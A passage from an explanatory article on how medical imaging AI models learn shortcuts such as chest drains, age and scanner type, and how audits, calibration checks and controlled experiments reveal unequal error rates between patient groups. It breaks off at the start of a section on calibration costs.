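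Resampling the test set can remove a gap in error rates between groups, but it doesn't change the errors the model makes on patients. In the original test set, the MIMIC-CXR model missed 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients. If the model treats signs of youth as evidence of health, it will miss younger patients of every race more often, and a comparison by race won't show this once the groups are matched by age.

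Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's data. On MIMIC-CXR, the model trained on CheXpert missed 19% of ill White patients and 25% of ill Black patients, the same rates as the model trained on MIMIC-CXR. They suggest that the gaps come from the makeup of the test patients rather than from anything either model learned. The test does not rule out a learned cause, however, because the two models could have learned the same cues. In both training sets, Black patients were younger than White patients, more likely to be labelled "No Finding" and less likely to have an effusion.

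### Calibration as a check on the model

If unequal error rates do not prove that a model is defective, auditors need some other sign. Pfohl and colleagues worked out which fairness measures an ideal model would satisfy when patient groups differ in several ways, including how common a disease is and how it looks. Equal error rates were guaranteed only in the case described earlier, where the groups differ only in prevalence and the model does not use group membership. An ideal model that used group membership was calibrated within every group in every case.

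Calibration is therefore a better test than error rates of whether a model could be more accurate for a group. If, among patients with a risk score of 30%, 30% of White patients and 40% of Black patients are ill, the model is not using information that would improve its predictions. If both figures are 30%, unequal error rates may only reflect differences between the patients.

This check can also miss problems. A model that relies on a shortcut can be perfectly calibrated at its own hospital, as the machine-only model was, and calibration against biased labels shows only that the model has reproduced the bias. Pfohl and colleagues add that calibration in a dataset may not hold in the wider population if illness, together with group membership or image features, affects who enters the dataset. The race comparisons on MIMIC-CXR may have this problem because they depend on records from intensive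 care.

### Ranking and error rates in 133 models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* examines whether the gaps in error rates come from how well models rank patients or from using one threshold for all groups. The researchers tested 133 models on 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Of these, 117 detect findings on chest X-rays, eight detect skin cancer and eight glaucoma. Each model combines one of 13 frozen encoders with a simple classifier. The researchers gave each model a single threshold, set to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

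They measured each gap as the highest value in any group minus the lowest. The gap is almost always above zero, even when a model works equally well for every group, because each value comes from a limited sample. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, they resampled patients 1,000 times, keeping all of a patient's images together. The table shows the results by race for the 117 chest X-ray models at the two hospitals that record race.

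| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate, in points (expected by chance) | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |
| Models with a significant gap in false negative rate | 0 | 0 |

These models detect diseases and other findings rather than "No Finding", so a missed illness counts as a false negative. A low false positive rate is not necessarily an advantage, since it may mean that the model gives everyone in the group low scores. On MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 models and the highest false negative rate in 61. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients' images and 28% of White patients'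 images, but it missed 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 30% in White patients. This pattern resembles the underdiagnosis Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported, although the gaps in false negative rates were not statistically significant. Those gaps are harder to measure because far fewer images have a finding than have none.

Differences by sex were similar. False positive rates differed significantly between men and women in 93 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 on CheXpert, 46 of 54 on PadChest, 36 of 90 on VinDr-CXR and none of 54 on the NIH images. AUROC differed significantly in only eight models, all on PadChest. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart and ranked women more accurately than men. The sex gap in false positives persisted among images with the same view and among patients in the same age band, as did most of the significant gaps by race.

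Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUROC between age groups, and 116 had one in the false positive rate. Changing the thresholds could not fully correct the 64 models with an AUROC gap, because they rank patients in some age groups less accurately. None of the skin and eye models had a significant gap by race, ethnicity or skin type, but some of these groups were small.

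The finding that AUROC doesn't differ by race is less secure than the finding that false positive rates do. On MIMIC-CXR, a gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be detected, which is more than the median gap of 0.06. The researchers also shuffled race between patients, so that there was no real difference, and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. When the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.078, their test detected it only 64% of the time. The models may therefore rank patients moderately less accurately in one racial group than in another without the researchers having detected it.

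The shuffled data also showed that simpler audits, which treat every image as independent, can greatly overstate the evidence for a gap between groups. Using this method, the researchers found a "significant" gap in false positive rates in about 52% of their tests, even though the groups differed only by chance. When they resampled whole patients, they found one in about 5%. The results differ because many patients have several X-rays, and a model tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

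### How a learned cue can shift a whole group's scores

Equal AUROCs count against the explanation that the models are much worse at recognising disease in some racial groups. They do not rule out shortcut learning, because a shortcut can shift the scores of everyone in a group together and leave the ranking within that group intact. In the earlier age example, the training prevalence in each age group had this effect.

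If the models follow prevalence in this way, a group's scores should be lower for diseases that are rarer in that group and higher for diseases that are more common. The effusion results from Glocker and colleagues fit this prediction. Effusion was less common in Black patients than in White patients at both hospitals, and the models had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate for Black patients.

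By contrast, a model trained to detect enlarged hearts missed the condition less often in Black patients, in whom it was more common, than in White patients. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on CheXpert Plus for *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. It missed 40% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 57% in White patients, with false positive rates of 11% and 6%. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. The reported accuracies imply that about 21% of the Black patients' images and 14% of the White patients' images had the label.

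Scores that follow the training prevalence explain both results better than a general tendency to underdiagnose Black patients. But two conditions are weak evidence, and there are other possible explanations, such as cases being more advanced and easier to see where a disease is common. The pattern also doesn't show which cue the model uses, since age, body size or imaging view could produce the same shift without the model using race.

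The choice of encoder made little difference to the gaps, which suggests that they come from the data or the classifier. Even with random encoder weights, all 13 models had significant racial gaps in false positive rates, with a median of 9 points. Encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group did no better, at 10 points. These results are compatible with a learned prevalence cue, because the classifiers on top of these encoders still learned from unbalanced data, and Glocker and colleagues had found that an untrained network preserves a good deal of information about race.

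If a prevalence cue causes the unequal errors, whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the difference in prevalence is real and lasting. Black patients could have a lower rate of effusion because they are younger, which will also be true at some other hospitals, or because of local decisions about whom to X-ray, which may differ elsewhere.

### Audits of models that combine images and text

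Many newer systems learn from images paired with written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. CheXzero learned to match the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR with their reports. To check for pneumonia, it compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and measures which matches more closely. In principle, such a model could avoid errors introduced by labelling software, but it can still learn any bias in the reports.

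*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* audited CheXzero on five datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly returned "No Finding" more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. This error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women in that age group and women over 80. As in the 2021 audit, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, so training on radiology reports did not remove the pattern.

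The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, on the three conditions the researchers highlight, but its rates of missed disease differed more between patient groups. If some patients' diseases were simply harder to see, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. If its racial mix matches the full dataset, only about 36 of the images show Black patients, and even fewer show Black patients with any one condition. So few images cannot support the reported p-values, which are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶. The researchers probably treated repeated resamples of the same images as independent data. They also averaged the three radiologists' results, which may have reduced gaps present in individual radiologists' readings.

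PadChest allowed a broader test because it has labels for many more findings. Of the 48 findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well, 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between men and women, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these figures must be unreliable. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, but only 163 images across all ages showed one.

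The disadvantaged group is sometimes the largest one. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report in *FairLLaVA* that several models that write radiology reports did worse on MIMIC-CXR for White patients, who are the dataset's largest group. A shared threshold can't directly explain this, because these models produce text instead of a yes-or-no answer. One possible explanation is that White patients' reports are harder to reproduce, since these patients are older on average and more often have an effusion.

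With a chatbot, auditors can change a patient's stated race or sex and keep the rest of the case the same, so age, prevalence and case mix cannot explain a difference in accuracy. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic quiz cases, each presented in eight versions with different combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, the researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy, and in four of them the models did worse for Black patients. They found none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The test measures how models respond to a description in words, and may reveal little about how they respond to cues in the image itself.

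### Finding groups that nobody recorded

All these audits depend on someone having recorded the attribute that matters. If a model fails on patients with pacemakers and no one has noted who has a pacemaker, a comparison by age, sex and race may miss the problem. Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to search for such groups automatically, using their model for enlarged hearts and 22,281 test images:

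1. Convert each X-ray into features with CLIP, a general model trained on everyday images and captions.
2. Combine these features with the predictions of the model under audit.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide a separate set of images into 15 groups of similar cases.
4. Assign the test images to these groups and measure the model's errors in each.
5. Check which recorded attributes are unusually common in each group.

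Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups the algorithm discovered, compared with 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, race, view and other diseases. However, the algorithm partly creates these differences, because it uses the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of images without one, because the algorithm had mostly grouped images that the model labeled positive.

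In another group, which contained many men with a high body-mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. The group with the second-lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. The imaging view and the presence of support devices were more strongly associated with the discovered groups than sex or race was. This supports the suspicion that acquisition factors and devices affect this model's errors more than demographic attributes do, though the researchers did not establish a cause.

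Bissoto and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by adding two artificial marks to X-rays, a bright line and a hospital tag, and making both more common in images with the disease. The method separated all four combinations of the marks. An audit that accounted for only one mark missed most of the difference in accuracy.

On real images, the groups depend on the tools used to find them. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a biomedical version, the range of accuracies stayed about the same, but several groups were now associated with lung disease, and one with older age. Some groups matched no recorded attribute, so a radiologist would have to examine the images to find what they had in common. The method is therefore better for suggesting what to investigate than for certifying that a model has no hidden weaknesses.

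### Why gaps change from one hospital to another

An audit at one hospital measures the combined effect of a model, its threshold and that hospital's patients. In the two-machine example, an audit at the training hospital would have found no gap, but one appeared at a second hospital where the groups used the machines differently. An audit can also find a gap that wouldn't exist at another hospital.

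Real models vary in the same way. The 117 chest X-ray models used the same thresholds everywhere, yet their median racial gap in false positives was twice as large on MIMIC-CXR as on CheXpert. The classifiers had trained on other patients from both hospitals, so these were not external tests. The gap could differ more at a hospital that contributed no training data.

When the researchers pooled the test patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, although none had a significant gap within either of the two hospitals that record race. In the pooled data, one model for pneumothorax raised false alarms on 34% of Asian patients' images and 11% of Hispanic patients' images. But all the Hispanic patients came from the Boston hospital and about three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of this gap may reflect differences between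 the hospitals rather than between races.

An internal audit can even lead to the wrong choice of model. The audit of CheXzero included a comparison with a conventional network trained on labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on test images from MIMIC-CXR, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

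## Experiments that strengthen, weaken or remove one cue

Researchers can test whether a suspected cue causes a gap in error rates by changing that cue, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the gap changes too. Audits and probes cannot replace this test, because an audit does not identify which cue causes the gap and a probe can detect information that the model does not use. Zech and colleagues changed the link between hospital and pneumonia, but they did not report error rates by patient group.

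### How shortcut testing works

Brown and colleagues developed a method for patient attributes such as age, which they call shortcut testing. They train many versions of a disease model whose features contain different amounts of age information, then check whether the versions with more of it are also more unfair. For a model that detects pleural effusion on the NIH X-rays, the steps were:

1. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features as the disease output.
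2. Choose a number λ and train the shared layers to lower a combined loss: disease loss + λ × age loss.
3. Repeat this with 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
4. Freeze each model's features and train a new linear layer to predict age from them. The layer's average error in years measures how much age information the features contain.
5. Measure how much each model's error rates change with age.
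6. Calculate the correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5 across the models.

λ scales the age output's gradient, which the training program uses to adjust each shared weight. A positive λ produces features that predict age better, and a λ of zero gives an ordinary disease model. With a negative λ, the program adjusts the shared layers to make age harder to predict, a technique called gradient reversal.

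A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. Predicting age from the ordinary effusion model's features gave an error of 11.9 years, so the features contained some age information. By varying λ, the researchers produced models with age errors across the range from 6.4 to 13.6 years.

To measure unfairness, Brown and colleagues fitted one curve to the ill patients and another to the healthy ones. Each curve gives the probability that the model calls a patient positive at a given age. They averaged the steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether they rose or fell, to get a number s, the separation. Over ten years of age, the odds of a positive result change by a factor of

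e^(10s)

If s is 0.01, the odds change by about 10.5% per decade. The ordinary models for effusion and two other labels had values of s between 0.01 and 0.02, so the odds changed by roughly 11% to 22% per decade.

### The effusion experiment

In the original NIH data, patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than patients without it. The researchers made a biased version of the data by preferentially removing older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version in which the two groups had similar ages. They then repeated the test on each version, leaving out any model with an AUROC below 0.8.

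| Data | Age difference between ill and healthy | Average AUROC | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Here a negative value indicates shortcut learning. Age information is measured by the error in predicted age, and a larger error means less information, so the correlation is negative if models with less age information are fairer. The shortcut was strong in the biased data and weak in the original data, and the researchers found no significant sign of it in the balanced data.

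They also compared models with similar amounts of age information, whose features all predicted age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in the 24 models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in the 43 trained on biased data. These percentages are changes in odds, so if a model detected 60% of effusions in 50-year-olds, a 47% rise would mean it detected about 69% in 60-year-olds. A 1.6% rise would leave the figure at about 60%.

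Both sets of models encoded about the same amount of age information, but only those trained on data in which age predicted effusion were very unfair. This is direct evidence against judging a model's fairness only by how much information it encodes about a patient attribute.

The biased models had a slightly higher AUROC, probably because the test images had the same age difference as the training images. Selecting models by AUROC on an internal test would therefore have favoured the least fair ones. Gradient reversal cut the biased models' separation by about half and reduced their accuracy only slightly. In the original data, reducing age information made the models a little fairer but less accurate overall. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, whether this counts as a shortcut depends on how much accuracy a hospital would accept losing.

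### Enlarged hearts and acne

Brown and colleagues applied the same test to race, using models that detect an enlarged heart in Black and White patients in CheXpert. Models whose features contained more race information had larger differences in error rates between the two groups (rank correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). The correlation is positive because the researchers measured race information by AUROC, which rises as the features contain more of it.

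Some of the alternative models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so detecting enlarged hearts did not require most of the race information that caused the gap. Kim and colleagues found that removing race information barely changed the AUROC gaps between racial groups. The two findings are compatible because Brown and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold.

The third test used a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions, and the model's features predicted age to within 9.6 years. The model was also much worse at recognising acne in older patients. The model's separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, compared with an average of 0.038 for the biased effusion models above. However, changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness (rank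 correlation −0.177, p-value 0.075).

Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few older patients with acne in the training data, or poorer labels for those patients. If one of these is the cause, removing age information would not help, but collecting more images of older patients with acne might.

The correlation for acne (−0.177) is close to the one for effusion in the original data (−0.224), but only the effusion result counted as evidence of a shortcut. With roughly 100 models in each test, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Age information probably does not explain most of the unfairness for acne, but the result does not rule out a weak shortcut.

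A correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. In the original effusion data, the correlation was statistically significant even though fairness improved only slightly. Brown and colleagues add that the test can mislead if λ does not reliably change the amount of age information, or if some patient groups are too small to measure their error rates well.

Gradient reversal removes any information that helps predict age, which may include signs of a pacemaker or a portable machine if these are more common in older patients. The method can therefore show that age-related information contributes to unfairness, but not which visible feature is responsible.

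### Chest drains and missed pneumothorax

A chest drain, the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, is easier to study as a shortcut because people can see it on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of those with pneumothorax, so the model's overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment.

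Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a network trained on CheXpert. Two data science students labelled drains until they had 300 images that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain. In each test, the researchers compared 300 images with pneumothorax against 300 images with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The table shows the AUROC for pneumothorax in both studies.

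| Training images | Test images | With drains | Mixed | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The network trained on CheXpert also did worse on NIH images without drains than on those with drains, and the gap was about twice as large as on CheXpert. Doctors at both hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so the shortcut still works on the NIH images. An external test that reported only a combined result for images with and without drains would not have revealed it.

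More training data did not close the gap either. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the network improved on both kinds of patient, but the gap between them shrank only from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on NIH.

These comparisons do not prove that the networks used drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on patients without them. Testing the networks on people who have a drain but no pneumothorax helps separate the two explanations.

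*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) compared networks' pneumothorax scores for images with and without drains. In both datasets and both sexes, the networks gave higher scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain higher scores in patients who don't have one. In both datasets, the networks did worst on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, as would be expected if they used drains as a shortcut.

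Digitally removing the drain from each image and leaving the lung unchanged would have given stronger evidence, because patients with drains may also have other tubes, or lung damage that looks like a pneumothorax.

### Whether drains explain a difference between women and men

Earlier researchers had found that chest X-ray models detected some diseases better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Some of the same researchers had tested whether differences in breast tissue, which seemed a likely cause, explained the gap, and had found little support for this. Olesen and colleagues therefore checked whether men and women had chest drains at different rates.

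| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A network that relies on drains should therefore miss pneumothorax more often in women on the NIH images and raise more false alarms in men on CheXpert. The group that the shortcut puts at a disadvantage can change between hospitals, even if the network uses no information about sex.

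The researchers tested whether chest drains explain the AUROC gap between men and women on CheXpert by changing which patients were in the test set. The gap was significant when drains occurred at their natural frequency in each sex (p < 0.001), but no longer significant when drains were equally common in both (p > 0.1). They concluded that drains cause a large part of the gap.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect on missed disease may be small. If a model missed 10% of pneumothoraces with drains and 40% of those without, which are invented rates, it would miss 25% of pneumothoraces in men and 27% in women at the NIH drain rates. This gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap between patients with and without drains, because men and women differ only modestly in how often they have a drain.

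Another result suggests that drains do not explain the whole gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found generally higher AUROCs for women, even in tests where all or none of the ill patients had drains. Drains cannot directly produce a difference between the sexes in such tests, but the test sets were small. A gap that is not statistically significant after balancing is also not necessarily zero. Olesen and colleagues note that the images on which their network did best and worst also differed in how common other illnesses were. This could help explain the gap, but they did not investigate it further.

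They found a similar pattern between atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and heart monitor cables. They used clustering to find the groups of images on which their network did best and worst, then labelled 100 images from each. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst group showed cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, 50% of the images in the worst group showed cables, compared with 99% in the best. This strongly suggests that cables raised the network's score. The researchers proposed that cables might also explain a gap between men and women, but did not report how often each sex had them.

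All these studies depend on drain labels, which are not very reliable. In the first study, 80% of NIH pneumothorax images had a drain, but fewer than half did in the sample used by Olesen and colleagues. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used drain labels made by a network instead of by people, and its results were close to those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. But in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked at five NIH images that software had labelled as having no drain and saw a drain in three of them.

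Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a frozen encoder trained on medical images and text. Their pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in patients without, with no notable difference between men and women. The small gap does not show that newer models ignore drains, because the researchers also sorted the healthy patients by drain. In each comparison, supposedly either all patients had drains or none did, so recognising drains could not help a model rank them. In the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, it could help separate ill patients with drains from healthy patients without them.

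### Adding a cue to synthetic brain scans

Researchers can rarely change only one cue when they study real patients. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* by generating 2,002 artificial brain scans. They began with an average brain and changed its overall shape to create different "patients". In half of these, they also deformed a region on the left side of the brain to represent a disease.

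They then deformed a second region to serve as the shortcut cue, in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. They made one version of the dataset with the cue close to the diseased region, one with it on the other side of the brain, and one without it. All three contained the same artificial patients, and the researchers trained the same network on each from the same five random starting points.

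The table gives the average error rates for patients assigned the cue and for the rest. In the first row, the researchers kept the same two groups but left the cue out of the images.

| Version | False negatives, cue group | False negatives, others | False positives, cue group | False positives, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Cue near the disease | 6% | 26% | 27% | 8% |
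| Cue far from the disease | 10% | 27% | 19% | 9% |

Without the cue, the network had almost equal error rates in the two groups. With the cue near the disease, it missed illness more than four times as often in patients without the cue and raised false alarms more than three times as often in patients with it. The two-machine example showed the same pattern. The patients and the training procedure stayed the same, so only the cue can have caused the change.

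The network's overall accuracy rose from 84.8% without the cue to 87.7% with the cue near the disease and 86.8% with it farther away. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the models with large fairness gaps. Distance may also affect the gaps, which were smaller when the cue was on the other side of the brain from the disease, but the researchers tested only one location on each side.

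Stanley and colleagues stress that the cue does not represent any real group of patients. The experiment shows that a single cue can cause unequal errors, but it can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

### Editing the cue in an X-ray

Another approach is to leave the trained model unchanged and use an image generator to change one attribute of each test X-ray. The result, called a counterfactual image, is meant to show how the patient's X-ray would have looked with a different view, age or sex. If the disease prediction changes, the model may depend on that attribute.

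Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten models to detect effusion, strengthening the link between the view and effusion in the training data from one model to the next. They then changed the view of the test images. This changed the prediction 11% of the time for the model trained without the link and 47% of the time for the one trained with the strongest link. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it gave little indication of the growing reliance on the view.

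After the generator changed the view, a separate classifier found the correct effusion status in only 73% of the images. The edits may have altered signs of effusion in some cases, or the classifier may have made mistakes. The researchers used the same kind of edit to test all ten models, so the rise from 11% to 47% is more informative than either figure alone.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used edited images to study sex and age. They made effusion more common among women in the training data by removing 80% to 95% of ill men and healthy women. They then tested the models on CheXpert images with equal numbers of men and women and the same prevalence of effusion in both.

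The ordinary test loss was almost the same for the unaltered model (0.444) and the model with the strongest link between sex and effusion (0.443). The researchers then generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and averaged the model's predictions over them. The loss calculated from these averages was 0.501 for the unaltered model and 0.614 for the biased one.

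In a simpler test, they left the model unchanged and multiplied its predicted odds of effusion by about 2.7 for every woman. The ordinary loss again stayed at 0.443, although this change would cause more false alarms and fewer missed effusions in women at any fixed threshold. An average over all patients can therefore hide a large shift between groups, because some predictions improve as others get worse.

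Edited images can also exaggerate the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, editing the images to change age and sex reversed 14.3% of the unaltered model's decisions and 15.8% of the decisions of the model with the strongest sex bias. Because these rates are so close, most of the reversals must have a cause other than that bias, such as age and sex links already in the data, real signs of disease that vary with age, or unintended changes by the generator. The researchers recommend checking the generator and testing models at other hospitals.

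*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* instead changed a trained model's internal features. It suppressed features from image regions associated with a shortcut and amplified those from regions associated with the disease, which generally reduced performance differences between groups. Because it did both at once, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from suppressing the shortcut.

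### How planted correlations compare with real ones

Experiments with planted correlations are most useful for judging real models if the links between cue and disease are about as strong as those in hospitals. The odds ratio measures the strength of both on a common scale. It is the odds of having the cue among ill patients divided by the odds among healthy ones, and it equals 1 if there is no link. The table gives odds ratios calculated from the reported percentages.

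| Cue | Ill patients with the cue | Healthy patients with the cue | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, men in CheXpert (natural) | 50.5% | 23.0% | 3.4 |
| Drain, women in CheXpert (natural) | 50.2% | 14.7% | 5.8 |
| Deformation in synthetic brains (planted) | 70% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Drain, in a test of remedies (planted) | 75% | 25% | 9 |

The planted link in the synthetic brains is about as strong as the natural link between drains and pneumothorax. The last row comes from Kina and Petersen, who selected images to make the link somewhat stronger than it is in CheXpert. Both experiments therefore use links of plausible strength, at least for cues that are treatment devices.

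Other planted links are much stronger. If men and women started with equal rates of effusion, removing 80% of men with effusion and 80% of women without it would create an odds ratio of 25 between sex and effusion. Removing 95% of each group would create an odds ratio of 400. Brown and colleagues created an 11.2-year age difference for effusion, which was much larger than the natural 3.1 years but smaller than the natural 18.6 years for acne.

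*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used breast MRI training sets in which one cue fully predicted whether an image showed a tumour. In one set, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength and every image without a tumour from a scanner with another. In a second set, the images with tumours came from White patients and those without from Asian patients. The table shows the accuracy of a standard network on validation images with the planted link and on test images without it.

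| Planted cue | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy without the link |
|---|---|---|
| None (smallest dataset) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The researchers report that the network trained with the field-strength cue classified images from the weaker scanners as positive and images from the stronger ones as negative. If one patient group were mostly scanned on the stronger machines, nearly all of its tumours would go undetected. The ethnicity cue also predicted the training labels perfectly but did much less damage, probably because ethnicity is harder to recognise in these images than the type of scanner. The harm from a shortcut therefore depends on both how strongly the cue predicts the label and how easily a network can recognise it.

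Such a complete link would be very unlikely to arise naturally in this dataset, because all the patients had breast cancer and one patient's scan normally provides images both with and without a tumour, all from the same scanner. It is more likely in datasets that combine ill patients from one source with healthy patients from another, as the early COVID-19 datasets did.

Hospital data also contain many cues, and planting one can change the others. If researchers remove older healthy patients to link age with disease, they may also remove many portable X-rays and pacemakers from the healthy group. The model could then rely on any of these cues. *MIMM-X* (2025) includes a more realistic test that plants a link between sex and effusion but keeps the natural link with age.

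Natural gaps in error rates can still be large. The enlarged-heart model that Bissoto and colleagues trained on CheXpert Plus missed 54% of enlarged hearts when the beam passed front to back and 41% when it passed back to front. The gap between the sexes was much smaller, with 54% missed in women and 52% in men. The gap between views is smaller than the 20-point gap that Stanley and colleagues created with their cue near the disease. It may not be due to a shortcut, because front-to-back images make the heart's true size harder to judge.

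## Does equal performance survive a move to new hospitals?

The controlled experiments changed one cue at a time, but when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere, its patients, machines and staff habits may all differ from those at the training hospital. The developer may have trained the model to have equal error rates across patient groups but checked this only on patients from the training hospital. Yang and colleagues tested on a large scale whether such equality holds at new hospitals.

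### An experiment with 3,456 models

The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, and tested them on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM. SIIM has 11,582 images from Bethesda, labeled only for pneumothorax. Each network detected "No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* repeated the training for four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 random choices of technical settings such as the learning rate, and three random starting points. This gives 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models. The preprint reports the same total and headline results, but its methods section mentions 15 choices of settings, which would make 4,320 models.

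The fairness gap is the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model misses illness. For age, the groups are patients aged 80 or over and those aged 18 to 40; for sex, women and men; for race, Black and White patients; and for race and sex combined, Black women and White men.

### Training methods that aim for equal error rates

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images, so a group that contributes 5% of the images has little influence on the result. Resampling increases that influence by drawing images so that each group appears equally often.

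GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It looks for the model that minimises

the largest value, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

The training program gives each group a weight. After each batch of images, it multiplies the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.6, and η is 0.1. After one batch, the second group's weight is 3% larger than the first's. If the losses stayed the same, it would be 4.5 times as large after 50 batches. The group with the higher loss therefore counts more and more in training until its loss falls.

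DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) is designed to remove the attribute from the model's features through gradient reversal, the technique that Brown and colleagues used to make age harder to predict. This can also remove signs of disease. In MIMIC-CXR, 31% of images from patients aged 80 or over show an effusion, compared with 8% of those from patients aged 18 to 40. A feature that responds only to effusion therefore helps to predict age, so DANN penalises it. The label-conditional form, CDANN, removes the attribute separately among images with the disease and images without it. A feature that responds only to effusion doesn't help to predict age within either set, so CDANN doesn't penalise it.

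The sixth method does not use patient groups. It averages the network's weights over the course of training, which often improves a model's performance on new data.

### Smaller gaps at the training hospital, and the cost in calibration

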